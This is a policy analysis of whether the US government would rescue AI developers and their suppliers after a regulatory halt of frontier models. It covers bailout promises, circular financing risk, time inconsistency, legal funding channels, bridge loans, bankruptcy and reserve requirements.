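Politicians and companies have argued over an AI bailout since November 2025, seven months before the June halt. Nearly all of them have had a market crash in mind, so their promises may not hold for losses the government itself caused.

### The backstop affair

OpenAI asked for federal support well before anyone called such support a bailout. In March 2025 it urged the White House to offer tax credits, loans and other help to companies building AI infrastructure, according to a letter to Altman from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (Warren, 2026). That October it asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and parts for the electricity grid. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees to help American manufacturers expand.

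On 5 November Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, went further at a Wall Street Journal event. She said the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance their chips. The interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she answered "Exactly." With a tax credit, the government pays a fixed share of a project's cost. With a guarantee, it pays the lenders whenever the borrower can't, so the bill could be far larger. Altman told a podcast the same day that he expected the government to end up as the "insurer of last resort", according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*

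Both soon backed away. Friar wrote that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. Altman wrote on 6 November that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions or lose in the market. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. Business Day (2025) quotes him calling the tax credit "super different" from loan guarantees to OpenAI.

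David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on 6 November that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said that the United States had at least five major developers and argued that if one failed, others would take its place, according to ProgramBusiness' *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Rejects Idea Of Federal Bailout* (2025). The next day, unnamed officials said that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

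Warren was not reassured. She pointed out that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but not industry-wide guarantees, which would also benefit OpenAI. She had also asked Sacks in November to commit the administration to not propping up AI companies, and by late January he had not answered.

Altman's wording leaves another gap that matters more for halts. A developer that the government has shut down hasn't necessarily made a bad decision or lost in the market, so it could ask for help without contradicting him.

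### What politicians have promised since

The debate over rescuing AI firms intensified in the autumn of 2026, as AI shares fell. Ruberry's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (2026) reports that Bessent rejected the idea of a "systemic" risk from the AI boom. A week later, Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI firms. It would rule out emergency lending, injections of capital and large payoffs for departing executives, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Federal help would instead go to workers, retirees and low-income communities.

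The draft resolution asked Congress to refuse money to firms that collapse because of "acute stress within the artificial intelligence market", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. A long halt would probably count as such stress, so this wording covers losses from a government order better than Altman's does. But the resolution is not binding, and Congress could undo even a binding ban by passing another law, which it could do within days in a crisis.

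In November Senator Schiff wrote in the Wall Street Journal that no AI company was too big to fail, and he planned a similar resolution in the Senate. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, wants lawmakers to promise the industry "not one dollar more", according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*. Some conservatives agree. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), an opinion article in Townhall, urges Republicans to support the same rule and apply it to other industries.

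Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, expects private companies to carry out any rescue. He acknowledged on 2 November that some AI firms may have heavy debts, but said that cash-rich companies hold these firms' shares and debt and could buy or fund a firm in trouble, according to Eastmoney's *白宫高官给AI市场“灭火* (2026). Senator Sanders also wants private money to cover any AI failure, but for very different reasons, saying that "Big Tech oligarchs" must pay.

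Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a scandal that also raised questions about chip sales to China. Trump lobbied the board directly, and it reinstated Huang 11 days later, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’* (2026) reports that Nvidia had lost $1.5 trillion in market value and regained nearly $1 trillion on the day he returned. Some critics called this the first AI bailout, but that label is exaggerated because the intervention cost taxpayers nothing. The episode does show that Trump would step in personally when the largest AI stock fell, even though his adviser Sacks had ruled out a bailout a year earlier.

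### Why a rescue might come

The best argument for a rescue is that too many others would suffer without one. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run vast data centres, were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. The wider AI sector was borrowing more than most governments, including Britain's, borrow in a year.

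The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) quotes the Bank's concern that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. A long moratorium would lower those expectations immediately. The Bank also says trouble at one firm can make it harder to finance similar projects, so a halt on one developer might raise borrowing costs for the others.

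In a circular deal, a chip maker invests in a developer, the developer promises to rent computing capacity, and a cloud provider borrows against that promise to buy the chip maker's chips. The International Monetary Fund counted 14 such deals since 2023, with about $300 billion of investment and $650 billion of debt, according to Horowitz's conservative opinion article *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. The deals support $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Nvidia alone has given guarantees that could cost it up to $118 billion. If a halted developer stopped paying, the loss could therefore fall on the company that had invested in it, supplied its chips and guaranteed its debts.

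A fall in AI share prices would also hurt households, because many Americans keep their retirement savings in funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large companies. Nvidia made up 8% of the index in October. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 2008 crisis, later explained that officials had rescued banks because a disorderly failure would have cost the economy much more than preventing it. Officials could apply the same reasoning to AI firms if retirement accounts fell.

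National security is another possible reason for a rescue. The AP reports that Trump sees the industry as vital to global competition and as an engine of the stock market. A bankrupt developer's engineers could leave for foreign rivals, and its model weights might be less well guarded while creditors fought over them. A government that had halted a model because it was dangerous would have a particular interest in preventing both.

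A halted developer would also have a moral claim that a firm in an ordinary crash lacks. It could argue that it was healthy until the government closed it and that the public, having benefited from the closure, should share the cost. Congress accepted a similar argument for airlines and small businesses in 2020, but the drilling companies got nothing after the 2010 ban. The claim would be even weaker if the developer's own carelessness had caused the halt.

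### Why it might not

Sacks's argument about rivals is strong when a halt applies to one firm. If Anthropic had to close for a year, its customers could buy from OpenAI or Google, and the economy would keep most of the benefits of AI. But the argument fails under a moratorium on every frontier developer, because no rival would be open. Hassett's argument is stronger in that case, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon earn most of their money from other businesses and could still buy or fund a weaker firm.

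A developer's failure would also destroy less than it seems to. The chips, buildings and model weights would survive a bankruptcy, and a new owner could use them once the halt ended. The staff are harder to keep, but if they moved to other American labs, the country would keep their skills.

Governments rescue banks quickly because depositors can all withdraw their money on the same day, and even a sound bank can fail within days. AI developers have no depositors, and their largest bills are spread over years in monthly payments. Anthropic's cash would last about two years in a complete halt. Politicians would therefore have time to let owners, lenders and suppliers negotiate. They could have less time if a company depends on new funding. Warren quotes a report that OpenAI needs "near-constant fundraising" to stay in business, and investors could refuse it new money within weeks of a halt.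 CoreWeave, which has about $50 billion of debt, also depends on further borrowing.

The banks themselves look fairly safe. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that euro-area banks lack material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, though losses could reach them through investment funds and other lenders. The Bank of England reported limited spillovers so far and, on the day of its AI warning, set out plans to let British banks hold less capital. However, both central banks are describing an ordinary correction, and neither tested its banks against a year-long halt.

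Public hostility is a big obstacle to a rescue. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, Lau and colleagues report. Democrats, many of whom have promised to refuse a bailout, take control of Congress in January. Governments also have less money to spend than they did in 2008, and the Bank of England notes that rising public debt limits their ability to respond to shocks.

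The price of insuring an AI firm's debt offers some evidence about whether investors expect a rescue. Horowitz cites a Reuters report that insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost 1,314 basis points, or about 13% of the insured amount each year. If lenders expected to recover 40% after a default, that price would imply roughly a one-in-five chance of default every year. The chance investors actually expect is lower, because sellers of such insurance also charge for bearing the risk. Still, buyers would not pay that much to insure a debt they expected the government to cover. Lenders seem to doubt that the government would rescue a firm in the middle of the supply chain, though they could think differently about Nvidia or the leading labs.

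### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to keep

Economists call the problem time inconsistency, meaning that a promise that is sensible to make becomes damaging to keep. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion for a year to build a data centre. There is a 90% chance that all goes well and the site and its earnings are worth $10.7 billion, and a 10% chance that the government halts the developer's models and the site is worth only $6 billion. Lenders could earn 4% on safe government bonds, so they want $10.4 billion back on average.

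| | Lenders expect no rescue | Lenders expect a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment they demand in a normal year | $10.89 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Value of the site in a normal year | $10.7 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Does the developer build? | No | Yes |
| Developer's expected gain | None | $270 million |
| Taxpayers' expected cost | None | $440 million |

If lenders expect no rescue, they charge extra to cover the 10% chance of getting back only $6 billion, and the project can't pay that much. If they expect a rescue, they lend at the safe rate and the developer builds. The developer keeps $300 million in a normal year, and taxpayers pay lenders the missing $4.4 billion after a halt. The project is worth $10.23 billion on average, less than the $10.4 billion the money would have grown to elsewhere, but the developer still profits because taxpayers carry the risk.

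The government could stop this by promising never to pay, if lenders believed the promise. In a 2012 paper on banks, *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, the economists Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole explained why lenders might not believe it, and why that depends on how many firms have borrowed. In their model, the central bank helps by cutting interest rates. This affects the whole economy, so it isn't worth doing for one bank but is when many are in trouble. Each bank is therefore safer taking risks when the others do too.

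The same logic could apply to AI. Suppose that one developer's failure would cost the rest of the economy only $2 billion, because rivals would buy its equipment and hire its staff. The government wouldn't spend $4.4 billion to prevent that. Now suppose that five developers have each built such a site and a moratorium stops them all. Rescuing them would cost $22 billion, but with nobody left to buy the equipment, letting all five fail would cost the economy $40 billion, so the government would pay even if it had promised not to. Each developer can foresee this, so it has a reason to borrow if it expects the other four to do so, and a reason for caution if it expects to be the only one.

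The theory shows that firms have this incentive, but not that it explains today's borrowing. Developers also borrow because they keep running short of capacity to serve customers, and the high cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt suggests that its lenders aren't counting on taxpayers. Private guarantees from Nvidia and Broadcom may currently encourage more borrowing than any hope of federal money, because the guarantees are written into contracts.

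### Officials who are afraid to order a halt

Heavy borrowing could also protect firms from being halted. In the example, suppose officials think a moratorium would prevent $20 billion of expected harm. If the five sites had never existed, the halt would cost little and the officials would order it. Once the sites exist, a halt would force officials to find $22 billion for a rescue or accept $40 billion of damage, so they might wait. An official who has to ask Congress for the $22 billion would probably count all of it against the halt, though an economist would object that it shouldn't count in full because the money moves from taxpayers to lenders and isn't destroyed.

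Developers could together become too costly to stop without planning to, even if each borrowed for ordinary reasons. The effect would grow over time, so a regulator who expects to need a halt one day has a reason to order it early, while debts are smaller, or to limit the debts.

The evidence so far is mixed. Officials halted two models from Anthropic, a company worth nearly $1 trillion, but they could expect little damage because its other models kept running. Trump's concern for the stock market and his intervention at Nvidia suggest that he would be much more reluctant to order a halt that shook the whole market.

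A compensation scheme set up by Congress in advance could also make a halt easier to impose, because officials could order one without fearing a wave of bankruptcies and developers might fight it less. The drawback would be more borrowing beforehand, as in the table. The scheme could limit that borrowing by covering only workers and small customers, or only part of the lenders' losses, so that lenders still had a reason to be careful.

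### Whether the support has already begun

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* that the US government has already started bailing out AI companies. It cites direct investment in these companies, tax credits for data centres, faster federal purchasing, help with foreign sales, and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres.

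In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition. Their examples of covert bailouts are a permitting bill that the Senate has passed, an exemption from securities rules for some data-centre debt, and a White House push in November to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents.

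The reply is that a subsidy pays a healthy firm to do more of something, such as building chip factories at home, while a rescue keeps a failing firm in business. By this test, most of the items on the AI Now list are subsidies, since the companies were growing fast when they got the help. Warren partly accepts the distinction. She supports tax credits and loan guarantees for critical industries but objects when taxpayers carry the risk and executives and investors keep the gains.

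Neither a wider tax credit nor federal purchasing would do much for a halted AI developer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) describes the 35% credit that OpenAI wanted extended. The credit would be worth $3.5 billion on a $10 billion project, but only if the company built the project, so it wouldn't help a halted developer pay for capacity it had already rented. Federal purchasing is a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, and agencies can't easily buy a service that the government has banned.

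The government would have a direct financial reason to rescue an AI firm if it owned shares in the firm. It took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, Altman has offered it 5% of OpenAI, and Trump has suggested a stake in Nvidia. If the Treasury owned 5% of a developer worth $1.3 trillion, its shares would be worth $65 billion, and a halt that halved the company's value would cost it $32.5 billion on paper. The Townhall opinion article questions whether a government would let a business it partly owned fail. Ownership would also give the government a reason not to halt the business in the first place, which could create a conflict of interest if the agency holding the stake and the agency regulating the business answered to the same president.

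### Where the money could come from

Congress could pay for a rescue by passing a law, as it did for banks in 2008 and airlines in 2020. Any bailout of a developer the size of Anthropic would probably require such a law, because Congress has limited all the other channels, either after earlier rescues or for other purposes.

The Federal Reserve can lend to businesses in "unusual and exigent circumstances", with the treasury secretary's approval. After 2008 Congress barred it from using this power to save a particular company from bankruptcy or to lend to insolvent firms. A lending programme must be open to a broad group, which the Fed defines as at least five eligible firms, and must take enough security to protect taxpayers. There are about five frontier developers, so they might meet that minimum, but a programme for them alone would look like an attempt to get around the rule. A general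 programme to buy corporate bonds, like the one that calmed markets for Boeing in 2020, would be easier to defend, but it would help Amazon or Oracle more than a developer that had just lost its income.

A 2010 law also lets regulators take over a large failing financial company and wind it down. That power covers firms that earn nearly all their income from finance, so it could apply to a lender to data centres but not to an AI developer. The law requires liquidation, so regulators can't use it to keep a firm going.

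The Defense Production Act lets the president support industries that national defence needs. In her November 2025 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren wrote that OpenAI had asked for grants or loan guarantees under this act. A guarantee requires a reasonable prospect that the borrower will repay, and Congress must normally receive notice of large guarantees and provide the money. The Energy Department's loans, which paid for the Three Mile Island restart, are for energy projects. Either program could keep a power plant or chip factory under construction during a halt, but neither is suited to paying a developer's cloud bills.

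The least visible way to rescue an AI firm would be through a legal settlement. A permanent federal fund pays judgments and settlements against the United States without a new vote in Congress. If a halted developer sued for a taking, the Justice Department could settle on generous terms, paid from that fund. But the department is supposed to settle for what a claim is worth, and most takings claims over a halt would be weak. A large settlement between an administration and a favoured company would also invite the subpoenas that Democrats have promised.

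### Bridge loans and suspended payments

A government that wanted to avoid a bailout could lend to a halted firm on strict terms. The 19th-century journalist Walter Bagehot gave the traditional rule that in a panic a central bank should lend freely to sound borrowers, at a high interest rate and against good security. For AI, the lender could accept only firms that were sound before the halt and had spent most of their own cash. Anthropic wouldn't qualify today, because it could pay for a complete three-month halt with less than a tenth of its money.

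The loan could rank ahead of older debts, forbid dividends, and give the Treasury rights to buy shares, as the airline aid did. Warren asked OpenAI whether it would share the gains from any federal support with the public, and rights to buy shares are a simple way to do that. Suppliers should also contribute, since most of the money would otherwise go to them. The loan might require them to postpone collecting half of their bills until the halt ended.

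Such a bridge loan works only if the halt is temporary. If regulators might never allow the model back on the market, the lender can't tell a sound firm from a failed one, and the loan becomes a bailout.

Congress could instead suspend the payments by law. Minnesota did something similar in the Great Depression, when it let homeowners delay foreclosure while they paid a reasonable rent. The Supreme Court upheld that law 5–4 in 1934 because it was a temporary response to an emergency. The Contracts Clause, which was at issue in that case, applies only to the states, so Congress has more freedom, but suppliers could still claim that the suspension took their property without compensation.

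During a complete halt, a three-month suspension of payments would let Anthropic defer nearly $18 billion. A law that covered only developers would move the problem to CoreWeave and the landlords, who would still have to pay their own lenders. The suspension would need to cover every debt in the chain, leaving the banks and investment funds at the top to wait for their money. They could probably manage three months, but a year would be much harder. Lenders would also charge more for AI projects afterwards, since they would know that Congress might suspend payments again.

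### Bankruptcy

Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a company keeps operating while a judge holds off its creditors and it works out a plan to pay them. It can also reject contracts it no longer wants. Rejection counts as a breach, but the supplier's claim for damages becomes an unsecured debt, which is usually paid only in part. A developer could use this to escape a minimum commitment like Anthropic's with Amazon.

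Suppose a developer has three years left on a computing contract at $10 billion a year. It rejects the contract in bankruptcy, and the cloud provider finds new customers at 70% of the old price. The provider has a claim for $9 billion, and if unsecured creditors get 30 cents on the dollar, it receives $2.7 billion and loses $6.3 billion. After an industry-wide moratorium, it might get only 20% of the old price. It would then have a claim for $24 billion, receive $7.2 billion and lose $16.8 billion. Bankruptcy can therefore keep the developer in business while causing losses that might force its supplier to file for bankruptcy too.

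Chapter 11 wouldn't end the halt, because its pause on debt collection doesn't stop regulators from enforcing safety rules. The company must also pay for any capacity it keeps using, and after 60 days it normally has to pay rent on any leased equipment it hasn't returned. Shareholders are paid last and often lose everything. That makes bankruptcy a poor choice for a rich firm in a short halt, and judges might not allow it. In 2023 an appeals court threw out the bankruptcy of a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary because the company wasn't in financial distress.

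A company in Chapter 11 also needs a new loan to keep operating. In an ordinary bankruptcy, private lenders compete to provide one because they are repaid first. They were unwilling to lend when General Motors failed in 2009, so the government supplied the money. Private lenders might also be unwilling if a moratorium covered every developer. The realistic alternative to a bailout could then be a bankruptcy with public lending, in which shareholders and creditors take losses before taxpayers do.

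### Reserves and insurance

Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for rescue. One way would be to require each frontier developer to hold enough cash to cover, say, three months of fixed payments. This is close to what Farhi and Tirole recommended for banks. They wanted to limit risky borrowing before a crisis because nobody would believe a promise to be tough during one. For Anthropic, the reserve would be about $17.7 billion, roughly 7% of what it has. The rule would cost more for developers with less cash, which are also the most likely to ask for help.

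The requirement would also need to cover cloud providers, because one developer's reserve would not protect CoreWeave if another customer defaulted. Reserves would tie up money that firms could spend on safety or research. They would also run out in a long halt, although by then the parties would have had time to renegotiate their contracts.

Insurers would struggle to cover a moratorium because they make money when customers' losses come at different times, and a moratorium would hit every developer on the same day. Coverage would also give developers less reason to avoid a halt. Insurers largely stopped covering terrorism after the 2001 attacks because many losses could come at once, and Congress created a federal backstop a year later.

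A shared fund might work when a halt applies to a single firm. US nuclear law requires every reactor operator to contribute after a serious accident at any reactor. A similar duty to compensate a halted rival's smaller customers and suppliers would give AI developers a reason to watch each other's safety practices, but also a reason to dispute every claim, since they would be paying a competitor's customers while already gaining business from the halt.
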